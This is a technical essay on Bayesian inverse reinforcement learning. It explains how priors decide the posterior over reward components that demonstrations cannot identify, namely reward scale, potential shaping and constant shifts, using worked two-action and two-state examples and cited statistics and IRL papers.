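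A prior can also link the two parts by ruling out combinations. For example, Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior for bounded rewards. If both rewards lie between −3 and 3, and r_A exceeds r_B by 1.386, then r_A cannot be below −1.61. The posterior for r_A is uniform from −1.61 to 3. Combined with the bound on r_B, the demonstrations have raised the lower end from −3, which Gustafson calls indirect learning.

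Similarly, under the optimal model, if the commuter always takes the direct train, the posterior for w is the prior with values below 4/3 removed and the rest scaled up to total one.

*Semi-parametric Bayesian Partially Identified Models based on Support Function* (Liao and Simoni, 2013) describes the general case, in which the data identify the set of possible values and the prior determines which values inside it are more likely. Even a prior that looks uninformative sets these probabilities, and *Uncertain identification* warns that the resulting posteriors can be spuriously informative. The uniform prior above gives a 65% probability that r_A is positive only because 65% of the interval from −1.61 to 3 lies above zero.

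### What a 95% interval promises

If A's true reward is 3 and B's is 1.61, the demonstrator still chooses A 80% of the time. Under the first prior, the 95% interval for r_A again settles at (−0.69, 2.08), so more demonstrations will not bring it to include the true value of 3.

In large samples, a 95% credible interval for an identified quantity normally also has about 95% coverage, meaning that whatever the true value is, about 95% of the data sets that could arise give an interval containing it. This doesn't hold in unidentified directions. Gustafson (2011), in *On the Behaviour of Bayesian Credible Intervals in Partially Identified Models*, points out that for any given true value, coverage there tends to either 0% or 100% as the sample grows, because the interval converges to a fixed one that either contains the true value or doesn't.

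A weaker guarantee still holds if the true rewards are drawn from the prior. The 95% interval then contains the true reward in exactly 95% of cases, for any number of demonstrations and even without identification. To see why, imagine drawing many rewards from the prior and generating a data set from each. The rewards that led to any particular data set follow the posterior, so 95% of them lie inside that data set's interval. Because this is true for every data set, it is also true on average across them.

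With unlimited data in the two-action example, the interval misses whenever the sum of the true rewards is more than 2.77 from zero, which happens for 5% of draws from the prior. About one draw in 900 gives a sum as far from zero as the 4.61 in the case above.

Whether the interval misses A's reward depends on more than how extreme that reward is. If A is worth 1.5 and B is worth 1.4, the interval ends at 1.44 and misses A's reward, although neither value is unusual by itself. The interval does contain A's reward when A is worth 2.5, an unusual value under the prior, and B is worth 0. Gustafson found the same pattern in a model of clinical trials where some patients ignore their assigned treatment. In many of the misses, the true treatment effect was near the middle of its prior.

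Gustafson also proves that misses are equally common at every value of the identified part. In the two-action example, 5% of the prior's rewards with d = 0 are misses, and so are 5% of those with d = 4. The observer therefore cannot tell from the demonstrations whether the true reward is a miss, and a miss is no less likely when the demonstrator's choices perfectly match the prior's expectations.

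*Interval Estimation for Messy Observational Data* (Gustafson and Greenland, 2009) tested how much it matters if the prior does not match the distribution that generates the true parameter values. It simulated 10,000 surveys of 500 people, some of whom did not respond. The unidentified parameter was the gap, in log-odds, between nonrespondents and respondents. The Bayesian analysis gave this gap a uniform prior from −2 to 2, while a naive analysis assumed it was zero.

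| Gaps used to generate the surveys | Coverage of 95% credible interval | Coverage of naive 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform from −2 to 2, matching the prior | 95% | 42% |
| Uniform from −1 to 1 | 100% | 67% |
| Uniform from −3 to 3 | 80% | 30% |
| Always 2 | 71% | 9% |

The priors for the identified parameters were also wrong in these simulations, but the first row shows that this did no measurable harm. Errors in the prior for the unidentified parameter directly affected coverage. They did the most damage when the prior was too narrow, and the naive analysis amounts to using the narrowest possible prior. In the two-action example, too, if real demonstrators' rewards have a standard deviation of 2 rather than 1, the interval for r_A contains the true value for only 67% of them, even with unlimited data from each one.

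An observer who watches many demonstrators can learn the right prior only for the parts of the reward that their choices identify. Gustafson and Greenland show that learning a prior from earlier studies works well when each study identifies its own parameter. In one of their examples, about 30 earlier studies were enough to obtain most of the possible gain in precision. But if a thousand people choose between A and B, the observer can learn only how the difference between the two rewards varies from person to person, not how their sum varies among people with the same difference.

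An observer could assume that everyone's r_A and r_B are independent and equally spread out, so that the sum varies as much as the difference does. Florens and Simoni analyze models of this general kind, where the assumed form of the prior makes an otherwise unidentified parameter learnable. The estimate is only as good as the assumption, which the choices cannot fully test. For example, the choices would be the same if all thousand people liked both actions more by the same amount.

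### Reporting over a set of priors

Two priors that agree about φ and disagree about λ given φ assign the same probability to every data set, so no demonstrations can favor one over the other. In *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models*, Giacomini and Kitagawa (2021) keep a single prior for φ, the identified part, where the data eventually override it. They replace the single conditional prior for λ given φ with every distribution that stays within the feasible set. Each of these distributions produces its own posterior, and the analyst reports the range of answers.

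The range is often easy to calculate. For a quantity such as r_A, let ℓ(φ) and u(φ) be the smallest and largest values it takes among the rewards compatible with φ. Across all the posteriors, its mean runs from

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(\varphi) \mid D] \quad \text{to} \quad \mathbb{E}[u(\varphi) \mid D].$$

For a claim such as "r_A is positive", the lowest probability under any posterior in the set is the posterior probability that every compatible reward satisfies the claim, and the highest is the posterior probability that at least one does. A robust credible region is an interval that contains the true value with at least 95% probability under every posterior in the set.

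If rewards are again bounded by −3 and 3, and the demonstrator chooses A 80% of the time in unlimited data, the posterior mean of r_A can be anything from −1.61 to 3, and the posterior probability that r_A is positive can be anything from 0 to 1. If the demonstrator had chosen A 99% of the time, the difference d would be 4.60 and r_A would have to be at least 1.60, so every posterior would assign probability 1 to r_A being positive. The value of d is the same under every posterior in both cases.

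These ranges also avoid a disagreement between Bayesian and frequentist statistics that *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models* (Moon and Schorfheide, 2012) analyzes. With enough data, an ordinary credible interval lies strictly inside the range of possible values. In the bounded example, it runs from −1.50 to 2.88 and excludes values that fit the demonstrations perfectly. Under certain conditions and in large samples, the robust region covers the full range with the stated frequency.

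Macroeconomists have used the method on models of how shocks spread through an economy, which have similar identification problems. *Fast Posterior Sampling in Tightly Identified SVARs Using 'Soft' Sign Restrictions (2026)* reports that in some earlier applications, much of the apparent information in the posterior came from the conditional prior. But in its own study of the oil market, the robust and ordinary intervals for the effects of a supply shock were similar, because the data and the model's restrictions confined those effects to a narrow range.

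The answers can be too wide to use. Without the bounds of −3 and 3, the feasible set places no limit on r_A, and the posterior mean of r_A could be any number. The full set of priors also includes some that nobody holds, such as one that assigns probability 1 to r_A = 3 whenever d is 1.386. Treating all these priors alike ignores what a user knows about which rewards are plausible.

Giacomini and colleagues therefore also describe smaller sets of priors for analysts who partly trust a benchmark prior. One set contains only priors within a chosen Kullback–Leibler divergence of the benchmark. Another contains mixtures in which the benchmark has a weight of, say, 90% and any other prior can make up the remaining 10%. With unlimited data, the first two-action prior gives an 84% probability that r_A is positive, and mixtures of this kind widen that to a range of 75% to 85%. The mean of r_A is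 still unbounded, because the remaining 10% can be placed arbitrarily far from zero. *Robust Bayesian Method for Refutable Models (2024)* considers priors whose density decreases as the departure from a baseline assumption grows.

An analyst can also vary the part of the prior that seems most arbitrary. If B's prior variance can be anything from 1/4 to 4 while A's stays at 1, the mean of r_A ranges from 0.28 to 1.11, and the probability that it is positive ranges from 62% to 99%, which includes the 84% from the first prior. The limits of 1/4 and 4 are also a judgment that the demonstrations cannot correct.

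Gustafson defends the single prior in a second 2011 paper, *Bayesian Inference in Partially Identified Models*. He compared the limiting posterior's density at the true value with that of a uniform distribution over the feasible set. The posterior's density was typically about 12% higher in a clinical-trial example and 21% higher in a genetics example, so its shape inside the feasible set can be useful. However, he drew the true values from the same prior that the analysis used, so the result supports using a prior only when there is already reason to trust it, and is little help in judging whether there is.

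One can also leave the feasible set unweighted. Tamer and Walker (2026), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models*, put their prior on choice probabilities instead of preferences and compute a posterior for the whole set of preferences that could explain those probabilities. Because the data identify the choice probabilities, they also identify the set, and under suitable conditions the influence of the prior vanishes as data accumulate. In the two-action example, this would give a posterior over lines on the map, which narrows to the single line r_A − r_B = 1.386. It would not assign probabilities to positions along that line, so anyone who needs a probability for r_A would still have to supply a conditional prior.

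## What decides the posterior over the scale of the reward?

Doubling every reward doesn't change an optimal demonstrator's choices, and it affects a Boltzmann demonstrator exactly as doubling beta would. A reward posterior still implies a distribution over scale, and what determines that distribution depends on the behavior model and on whether the demonstrator made any mistakes.

### Fixing beta fixes the unit

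For the demonstrator who picks A over B 80% of the time, the difference d = r_A − r_B came out at 1.386 only because beta was assumed to be 1. Without that assumption, the log-odds of choosing A, ln(0.8/0.2), determine only a product, even with unlimited data:

$$\beta\, d = 1.386.$$

An observer who assumes that beta is 2 infers that d is 0.693, and one who assumes that beta is 0.1 infers that d is 13.86. Doubling the assumed beta halves every inferred reward but leaves the predicted choices the same.

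With limited data, the halving is exact only if the observer also halves the width of the prior. If the prior stays the same, a larger beta describes a more reliable demonstrator and does not just change the unit. Gao (2026), in *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality*, states more generally that a normalization is harmless only if anything the analyst adds afterward, including a prior, respects the sets of equivalent parameters.

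Doubling beta also doesn't halve the inferred reward if the observer has fixed part of that reward in advance. In the commuter example, the reward for ten minutes of travel is fixed at −1, and with beta at 1, taking the direct train on 65% of days implies w = 2. With beta at 2, the difference between the two Q-values falls from 0.6 to 0.3, but w falls only to 1.67, or about 17 minutes of travel instead of 20.

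Here beta describes something about the commuter that further data can test. Suppose the direct train becomes ten minutes slower. A commuter with beta = 1 and w = 2 would then take it on 40% of days, and one with beta = 2 and w = 1.67 on 20%. Because the value of travel time is known, the observer can use it as a unit for measuring the noise.

If beta is unknown and no reward is fixed, nothing supplies the unit. For any positive number c,

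$$P(D \mid cR,\ \beta/c) = P(D \mid R,\ \beta),$$

so the likelihood has a ridge of exactly constant height, which in the two-action example is the curve βd = 1.386. Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, find the same ridge for players in competitive games. A highly rational player with little at stake behaves exactly like an erratic one with a lot at stake. To separate the two, they assume a length for the vector of reward weights.

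### The same convention in economics

Economists who study choices among products or travel routes have long worked with this ambiguity. In their discrete choice models, each option has a utility made up of a systematic part, which depends on attributes such as price and travel time, and a random error. The person picks the option with the highest total. If the errors are independent and follow a type I extreme value distribution, the choice probabilities have the Boltzmann form, and the standard deviation of the error is

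$$\frac{\pi}{\sqrt{6}\,\beta} \approx \frac{1.28}{\beta}.$$

Fixing beta is therefore the same as fixing the error variance. Economists call beta the scale parameter and commonly set it to 1 (Bierlaire, *Derivation of the logit model*), which makes the error variance π²/6, or about 1.6. The coefficients measure each attribute's effect relative to the standard deviation of the unobserved factors, according to the SAS manual *The BCHOICE Procedure*. With an error variance of π²/6, they are about 1.3 times as large as they would be with a variance of 1.

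The convention has carried over to work that joins the two fields. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) equates the log-odds of two actions with the difference between their Q-values, with no scale parameter, which amounts to setting beta to 1.

Gao works out which results stay the same when the convention changes in a model of choices between two options. Choice probabilities do, and so do ratios of coefficients, except those that involve the constant term. Levels of utility and percentage changes in utility do not, because they depend on an arbitrary zero point. For example, warming from 1°C to 11°C is an increase of 1,000% in Celsius but 3.6% in Kelvin. For a reward posterior, a statement about a ratio, such as "a change of trains is as bad as 20 minutes of travel", can have empirical content, but "the reward for changing trains is −2" has none until the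 observer gives the unit.

The convention also complicates comparisons between people. If a second demonstrator picks A 94% of the time, the log-odds are 2.77, twice those of the first. The second person may care twice as much about the difference between A and B, or care only as much as the first but choose twice as consistently.

*Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models* (Hess and Train, 2017) argues that the many published papers claiming to separate these explanations are mistaken. Some of those papers use a model with a single parameter for differences in scale between people, but that parameter also captures any other reason a person might respond strongly to several attributes at once. For example, people who respond strongly to rebates on efficient appliances also tend to respond strongly to cheap financing. *Scale heterogeneity and its implications for discrete choice analysis*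 (Davis, Kragt and Burton, 2020) uses two choice experiments to show that the reported parameters varied with arbitrary normalization decisions.

### An optimal demonstrator

Under the optimal model there is no beta to supply a unit, and the likelihood is flat along every ray from the origin.

Suppose the prior for the difference d is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation τ. The demonstrator picks A, so the observer learns that d is positive and nothing else. The posterior is the right half of the bell curve, scaled up to total one. This half-normal distribution has

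$$\mathbb{E}[d \mid D] = \tau\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80\,\tau, \qquad \mathrm{SD}[d \mid D] = \tau\sqrt{1 - 2/\pi} \approx 0.60\,\tau.$$

An observer with τ = 1 reports a mean difference of 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.60, and an observer with τ = 100 reports 80 and 60. The first choice moves the mean away from zero and reduces the standard deviation by 40% because it reveals the sign of d. The distribution of the size |d| stays the same, and a thousand more choices would add no information.

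With many rewards, the posterior can make the scale look precisely measured. Suppose the rewards of 100 states have independent normal priors with mean zero and standard deviation τ. The length of the reward vector (the square root of the sum of the squared rewards) then has a prior mean of about 10τ and a standard deviation of about 0.7τ. Length and direction are independent under this prior, and an optimal policy depends only on direction, so the posterior for the length is the same as the prior. An analyst would report the scale to within about 7%, although the demonstrations contain no information about it.

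A uniform prior between −Rmax and Rmax has a similar effect. With 100 states, it gives a 99.4% probability that the largest reward in absolute value is within 5% of Rmax, and optimal demonstrations don't change that probability.

### A noisy demonstrator who makes no mistakes

A Boltzmann demonstrator with a large reward difference rarely errs, so a sample may contain no mistakes at all. With beta fixed at 1, the log-likelihood of n choices that all favor A is

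$$\log P(D \mid d) = -n \log\left(1 + e^{-d}\right) \approx -n\,e^{-d} \quad \text{for large } d.$$

For ten such choices, it rises steeply at first and then levels off just below zero:

| Difference d | Log-likelihood | Probability of ten consistent choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.13 | 4% |
| 2 | −1.27 | 28% |
| 3 | −0.49 | 62% |
| 5 | −0.067 | 94% |
| 10 | −0.0005 | 99.95% |

The choices are strong evidence against a difference of 1, but they barely distinguish 5 from 10 and in practice cannot distinguish 10 from 1,000. They therefore put a lower bound on the scale. If we set that bound where the probability of the data falls to 5%, it is 1.05 after ten consistent choices, 3.5 after a hundred and 5.8 after a thousand. Each tenfold increase in the data raises the bound by only about 2.3 (ln 10), so raising it to 10 would take about 66,000 consistent choices.

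One mistake changes this. If the demonstrator picks A nine times and B once, the likelihood peaks at a reward difference of 2.2 and is about 850 times lower at 10. The scale is identified under this model, but the evidence against large values comes from mistakes. Until the first mistake, the posterior's upper tail has the same shape as the prior's.

To see how much the choice of prior matters, take four priors centered on zero, each with half its probability between −2 and 2, and update each on the same ten consistent choices:

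| Prior on d | Posterior mean | 95% credible interval | Probability that d exceeds 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from −4 to 4 | 3.0 | 1.3 to 4.0 | 0 |
| Normal, standard deviation 2.97 | 3.9 | 1.4 to 7.7 | 0.2% |
| Laplace, scale 2.89 | 5.2 | 1.4 to 13 | 8% |
| Cauchy, scale 2 | Infinite | 1.4 to 118 | 29% |

The intervals have nearly the same lower ends because the data determine them. The upper ends differ by a factor of about 30 because the priors' tails fall at different rates. A normal density falls off as exp(−d²/2τ²), which rules out large differences almost as firmly as a bound. The Laplace density falls more slowly, at an exponential rate. The Cauchy density falls only as 1/d², which is too slow for the posterior to have a finite mean, so a few enormous samples would dominate any average.

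The likelihood approaches 1 as d grows, so a flat prior over all real numbers gives no valid posterior until the demonstrator makes a mistake.

A bounded prior can fail in the opposite way. After a thousand consistent choices, the floor of 5.8 lies above the uniform prior's limit of 4, so the posterior concentrates just below the limit, with a 95% interval from about 3.8 to 4.0. This narrow interval results from the limit the observer chose and could be mistaken for a precise measurement, even though the data are evidence against that limit.

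### What published systems assume

Researchers usually choose both beta and the width of the prior by hand. Ramachandran and Amir describe their coefficient as how confident they are in the expert's ability to choose well. They acknowledge that the model should formally condition on it, but treat it as given for simplicity. Bajgar and colleagues (2024) set beta to 3 by default. They use independent normal priors with a standard deviation of 10 for the rewards in a small gridworld, and a Gaussian process prior with a scale of 1 for three simulated control tasks.

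These numbers have to be read together. In a one-step choice between two actions with independent normal rewards, the demonstrator picks the better action more than 99% of the time only if beta times the reward difference exceeds 4.6 in absolute value. The prior probability of such consistent choices is therefore the probability that the prior gives to differences that large.

| Beta | Prior standard deviation of each reward | Probability of more than 99% reliability |
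|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 3 | 1 | 28% |
| 3 | 10 | 91% |

With the last pair of settings, the observer expects a nearly faultless demonstrator before seeing any data. Most samples would then contain few mistakes, and the prior would largely determine the posterior over the scale, as it does under the optimal model.

The gridworld of Bajgar and colleagues seems to illustrate this. Its nine tiles include a goal worth 10 and an unsafe tile worth −30, and the 50 demonstrated steps never enter the unsafe tile. Nearly all of the posterior gives that tile a lower reward than the two tiles below it, and the distribution of its reward is strongly skewed. We would expect this if the demonstrations limit how good the tile could be but the prior determines how bad. A wider prior would then probably lengthen the lower tail.

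If the coefficient is held fixed, a range that is too narrow can exclude every reward that would explain a reliable demonstrator. Suppose the coefficient is 1, the discount factor is 0.9 and each state's reward lies between −0.01 and 0.01. The optimal Q-values of two actions in the same state can then differ by at most 0.18, so a demonstrator choosing between them would pick the better one at most 55% of the time. Ramachandran and Amir's proof that their sampler is fast requires a small range, and they note that multiplying all the inferred rewards by a constant afterward does not change the optimal policy. However, this rescaling does not correct the effect that the small range has already had on the inference.

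Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, give beta a Gamma prior and sample it together with the reward. This lets the observer express uncertainty about the demonstrator's reliability, but it does not make the scale any easier to learn, because the priors on beta and the reward still determine how the posterior spreads along the ridge.

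## What decides the posterior over potential shaping?

Demonstrations cannot identify the reward's scale, and potential shaping adds one more unidentified direction for every state. The conditional prior alone determines how the posterior spreads over the shaping directions. When the rewards have independent normal priors, this spread has an exact formula.

### The formula for independent normal priors

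The formula of Cao and colleagues for all the rewards that produce a policy π can be put in vector form:

$$r = r_0 + Mv, \qquad (Mv)(s,a) = v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s').$$

Here r lists the reward of every state-action pair, r₀ lists (1/β) log π(a | s) for each pair, and v is any function of the state. The matrix M has one row per pair and one column per state. For a Boltzmann demonstrator, r₀ instead lists the gap between each action's Q-value and the best Q-value in that state, and the other terms are unchanged. Adding δ to v is the same as shaping the reward with potential −δ. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), the economists Magnac and Thesmar proved in 2002 that two utility functions with the same choice probabilities differ only by a shaping term of this kind.

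Now give every entry of r an independent normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and hold the policy fixed. Changing variables from r to π and v introduces a volume factor, but this factor depends only on π, because v enters through a constant matrix. The conditional prior is therefore

$$p(v \mid \pi) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert r_0 + Mv \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The exponent is quadratic in v, so v is normal, and completing the square gives

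$$v \mid \pi \;\sim\; \mathcal{N}\left(-(M^\top M)^{-1} M^\top r_0,\;\; \sigma^2 (M^\top M)^{-1}\right).$$

The inverse exists whenever gamma is below 1. If Mv were zero, each v(s) would equal gamma times an average of values of v. The largest absolute value of v would then be at most gamma times itself, so v must be zero.

This is the least-squares formula from regression. The mean of v minimizes the sum of squared rewards, so with unlimited demonstrations the posterior mean is the smallest reward that explains the policy. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, prove that every class of rewards related by shaping contains exactly one such smallest member. The posterior is centered on this reward because the prior is centered on zero, not because anything about the demonstrator makes it more likely to be the true one.

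The covariance depends on σ and the environment but not on r₀, so the demonstrator's behavior shifts the center of the distribution without changing its width. Summed over all state-action pairs, the prior variance is SAσ². Even with unlimited data, Sσ² of it remains, which is a fifth of the total when each state has five actions.

### Two rewards for the same choices

Take an environment with two states, two actions in each, and gamma at 0.9. In s1, "go" leads to s2 and pays 1, while "stay" leads back to s1 and pays 0. Both actions in s2 lead back to s2 and pay 0. The task never ends, so s2 can have a nonzero potential. Shaping with a potential of −4 at s2 and 0 at s1 gives a second reward:

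| | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| "Go" in s1 | 1 | −2.6 |
| "Stay" in s1 | 0 | 0 |
| Either action in s2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Sum of squares over the four pairs | 1 | 7.08 |
| Q-value of "go" | 1 | 1 |
| Q-value of "stay" | 0.9 | 0.9 |

A Boltzmann demonstrator with beta equal to 1 goes 52.5% of the time under both rewards, so the data favor neither. The prior favors the original reward by a density ratio of exp(6.08/(2σ²)), which is about 190,000 to 1 when σ is 0.5, 21 to 1 when σ is 1, and 1.13 to 1 when σ is 5.

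A uniform prior between −3 and 3, by contrast, gives the two rewards equal density, and one between −1 and 1 rules out the shaped reward. A flat prior without bounds again gives no valid posterior. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) shows that even a bounded uniform prior makes some optimal policies more probable than others.

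The odds also depend on how the analyst lists the actions. If s2 had a hundred interchangeable actions instead of two, the shaped reward would assign 0.4 to each of them, and the odds against it at σ = 1 would rise from 21 to about 53,000. Jenner and colleagues put explicit weights on transitions for a related reason, because using an unweighted sum also implicitly chooses weights.

Within the class, the prior density is highest at the smallest reward, not the original one. The smallest reward is 0.007 for "go", −0.071 for "stay" and 0.032 for each action in s2, and with σ = 1 its density is 1.6 times that of the original. The posterior for the reward of "go" has a mean of 0.007 and a standard deviation of 0.996, almost the same as the prior. Unlimited demonstrations establish that going is better than staying by 0.1, but they give almost no information about the reward for "go" itself.

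### When the environment changes

Now suppose the two actions in s1 swap destinations, so that "go" returns to s1 and "stay" leads to s2, while the rewards stay attached to the same states and actions. Under the original reward, choosing "go" forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Under the shaped reward, "go" loses 2.6 at every step, while "stay" leads to s2, which is worth 4, and so has a Q-value of 3.6. A planner with the shaped reward therefore chooses "stay", which is worth 0 under the original reward.

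The theorem that shaping preserves optimal policies in every environment assumes that the shaping term uses the state the agent actually reaches, so this result doesn't contradict it. The −2.6 for "go" includes −3.6 for arriving in s2, which no longer applies once "go" leads elsewhere. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used this argument to explain why learned rewards often fail in new environments. Letting the reward depend on the next state doesn't help by itself, because the demonstrator could never reach s1 by choosing "go", so we can't infer the reward for that transition from its behavior.

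Skalse and Abate prove more generally that if the transition probabilities change in even one state, some rewards that fit the original behavior equally well are as far apart in the new environment as the paper's distance measure allows. The same is true of any change in the discount factor, as long as actions affect what happens next. In the unswapped example, a planner that uses the shaped reward with a discount factor of 0.85 values going at −2.6 + 0.85 × 0.4/0.15, or about −0.33, so it stays put.

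With σ = 1 and unlimited demonstrations from the old environment, the Bayesian observer assigns a 49.5% posterior probability to "go" being the better action in the swapped environment. The posterior mean narrowly favors "stay". Odds of 21 to 1 against one particular alternative reward give little assurance about which action is better, because the class contains a continuum of other rewards.

Demonstrations from the swapped environment would quickly distinguish the original reward from the shaped one. With beta at 1, the demonstrator would go almost always under the original reward and 5% of the time under the shaped one. Together, the two environments meet Cao and colleagues' condition for identifying the reward up to a constant. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study how to choose environments when demonstrations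 are hard to obtain. Their algorithm first cycles through the available environments for a rough estimate, then collects demonstrations where they would add the most information to what is already known. In their experiments, it needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward.

A known deadline can also help distinguish rewards that differ by potential shaping, even within a single environment. At the last step before the deadline, the demonstrator's choice depends only on immediate rewards. In the last step of the two-state task, a Boltzmann demonstrator would go 73% of the time under the original reward and 7% under the shaped one. Cao and colleagues give conditions under which such data identify the reward up to a constant. Their result requires that the reward stay the same over time and that the observer know the final state's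 value.

### A constant shift looks much wider in values than in rewards

Raising every reward by δ raises every value by δ/(1 − γ), which is 10δ when γ is 0.9 and 100δ when γ is 0.99.

In the two-state example, if the only shifts allowed are those that add the same amount to all four rewards, that amount has a posterior standard deviation of 0.5σ, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 5σ in value. With all shaping directions included, the standard deviation is 5.4σ for the value of s1 and 6.0σ for the value of s2, but only 1.2σ for the difference between them. Credible intervals for state values will therefore be very wide, mostly because of uncertainty about a shared level that affects no choice in a task that never ends.

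The average of the four rewards keeps its prior distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5σ, whatever policy is demonstrated. The average reward is therefore one of Poirier's untouched quantities.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

The strongest common assumption about shaping is that the reward depends only on the state, which typically leaves just the constant shift open.

Fu and colleagues built this assumption into a practical algorithm, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL). AIRL trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's behavior from the learner's, and trains the learner to make the two indistinguishable. The classifier's score is g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s), where g is the inferred reward and h absorbs the shaping. If g may also depend on the action and h is left out, the algorithm converges to the advantage, which is an action's Q-value minus the state's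 value. The advantage is the member of the class with v = 0, and it only reproduces the expert's habits.

"Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (AIRL) proves that if the true reward depends only on the state, and the environment links its states in a suitable way, then a state-only reward that explains the expert will produce the right policy under any dynamics. In small random environments, state-only AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant, while the version whose reward could also depend on actions did only slightly better than random behavior once the transitions changed. In a maze whose wall moved between training and testing, only state-only AIRL reached the goal consistently. When a simulated four-legged robot lost the use of two legs, state-only AIRL scored 130, compared with −59 for a policy copied from the expert and 316 for training on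 the true reward.

The restriction had a price when nothing changed. On a standard running task, state-only AIRL scored 892 and the unrestricted version 1,839.

Cao and colleagues later found that the linking condition is not precise enough. Fu and colleagues call two states linked if some state can lead to either of them, and require that chains of links connect all states. An environment with a single action can satisfy this condition, but demonstrations there reveal nothing about the reward because the demonstrator has no choice. The exact requirement, described earlier, is that the differences between *actions* rule out every potential except a constant.

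Demonstrations can also refute the assumption that reward depends only on the state. In the earlier count for 100 states and 5 actions, a state-only reward must satisfy 400 equations, and a typical environment leaves only 99 differences in v to adjust. The remaining 301 equations restrict the policy itself. If the observed choices clearly violate them, the demonstrator cares about actions, or the behavior model is wrong.

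The two-state example is too small for such a test. There, the state-only assumption implies that s2 gives 0.11 more reward per step than s1. After the swap, "stay" leads to s2, so the observer is certain that "stay" is right. This is correct if the demonstrator was trying to reach s2, but if it liked the action "go" itself, the observer loses a value of 10. The assumption has moved the probability of "go" from 49.5% to zero, and the demonstrations are the same in both cases.

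State-only rewards are reasonable when the demonstrator wants a particular outcome and does not care how it is achieved, as with reaching a place or keeping a room at some temperature. They are a poor choice when effort, fuel use or discomfort depends on the action. The analyst can sometimes fix this by including the relevant quantity, such as remaining fuel, in the state.

### Sparse rewards

A sparse prior expresses the belief that most rewards are zero. The usual choice is the Laplace prior, which penalizes the sum of absolute rewards. This sum is 1 for the original two-state reward and 3.4 for the shaped one, so with a scale of 1 the prior favors the original by 11 to 1. But its most probable reward is a third one, with a penalty of 0.1 for "stay" and zero for everything else. Like the original, this reward has a single nonzero entry, but the entry is smaller in magnitude.

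| Prior | "Go" | "Stay" | Each action in s2 | Best action after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent normal | 0.007 | −0.071 | 0.032 | "Stay", narrowly |
| Laplace | 0 | −0.1 | 0 | "Go" |
| State-only, independent normal | −0.056 | −0.056 | 0.056 | "Stay" |

*Most probable reward under each prior, with unlimited demonstrations. The true reward pays 1 for "go" and 0 otherwise.*

The table describes only the peak of each posterior. A Laplace posterior is continuous, so samples from it almost never contain an exact zero, and for the swapped environment it still gives close to even odds. An observer who believes that most rewards are zero needs a prior that puts positive probability on exactly zero.

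Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, used sparsity to make rewards easier to read. They searched over potentials for the equivalent reward with the smallest average absolute value. They tested this on a 10-by-10 gridworld with a reward of 1 at the goal, after adding shaping to the reward, in one case with random potentials. The search returned something close to the original reward. It worked much less well on rewards learned from demonstrations or comparisons. Those stayed noisy under every potential, which suggests that they contained errors that shaping cannot explain and that choosing a sparse equivalent reward cannot remove.

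Sparsity can also apply to changes in the reward over time. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, consider a demonstrator whose reward may differ at every step before a deadline. This again leaves a shaping direction unidentified for each state at each step. They choose the reward that changes as few times as possible, and give an algorithm that finds it exactly in polynomial time. They acknowledge that no consensus exists on how to pick one reward from the feasible set.

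Sparsity suits tasks where only a few events matter, such as reaching a goal or hitting an obstacle. It is a poor fit for the commuter, because every leg of that journey carries some penalty. Under a Laplace prior, a single reward of 0.6 for boarding the direct train, with no penalty for travel time, could explain the 65% preference for that train.

### Smooth rewards

A Gaussian process prior makes the rewards of similar situations similar. It replaces the independent prior with a normal prior whose covariance matrix K has large entries for similar pairs, and the formula becomes

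$$v \mid \pi \;\sim\; \mathcal{N}\left(-(M^\top K^{-1} M)^{-1} M^\top K^{-1} r_0,\;\; (M^\top K^{-1} M)^{-1}\right).$$

The posterior now concentrates around the smoothest small reward in the class, where K defines smoothness.

Whether a smoothness prior discourages shaping depends on the reward's inputs. Suppose an agent walks along a corridor to a goal, the discount factor is 0.9, and the potential rises by 1 with each cell toward the goal. At cell x, shaping then adds 0.9 − 0.1x to a step toward the goal and −0.9 − 0.1x to a step away. Each amount changes by only 0.1 per cell, so a prior that is smooth across cells but lets the two directions differ will hardly penalize shaping. It may even give a shaped reward that encourages progress a higher probability than the true reward, which is not smooth because it spikes at the goal.

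If the reward depends only on the state, that shaping is impossible, and smoothness affects the constant shift instead. The average reward of two states has a prior standard deviation of 0.71σ if their rewards are independent and 0.99σ if their correlation is 0.95. A smooth prior therefore leaves more uncertainty about the overall reward level, which is multiplied by 1/(1 − γ) in the values.

In *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, Levine, Popović and Koltun put such a prior on a reward that depends on state features, and let the data determine how much each feature matters. They tested it in gridworlds scattered with colored objects, where the true reward depended on the distance to objects of two colors. With 16 or more short demonstrations, the learned reward led to policies as good as those from the true reward, even in new worlds with the objects in other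 places. But the true reward in these tests depended only on the state features given to the method. Assuming a reward of this form ruled out most of the shaping, and smoothness mainly helped to extend the reward to states that the demonstrations had not visited.

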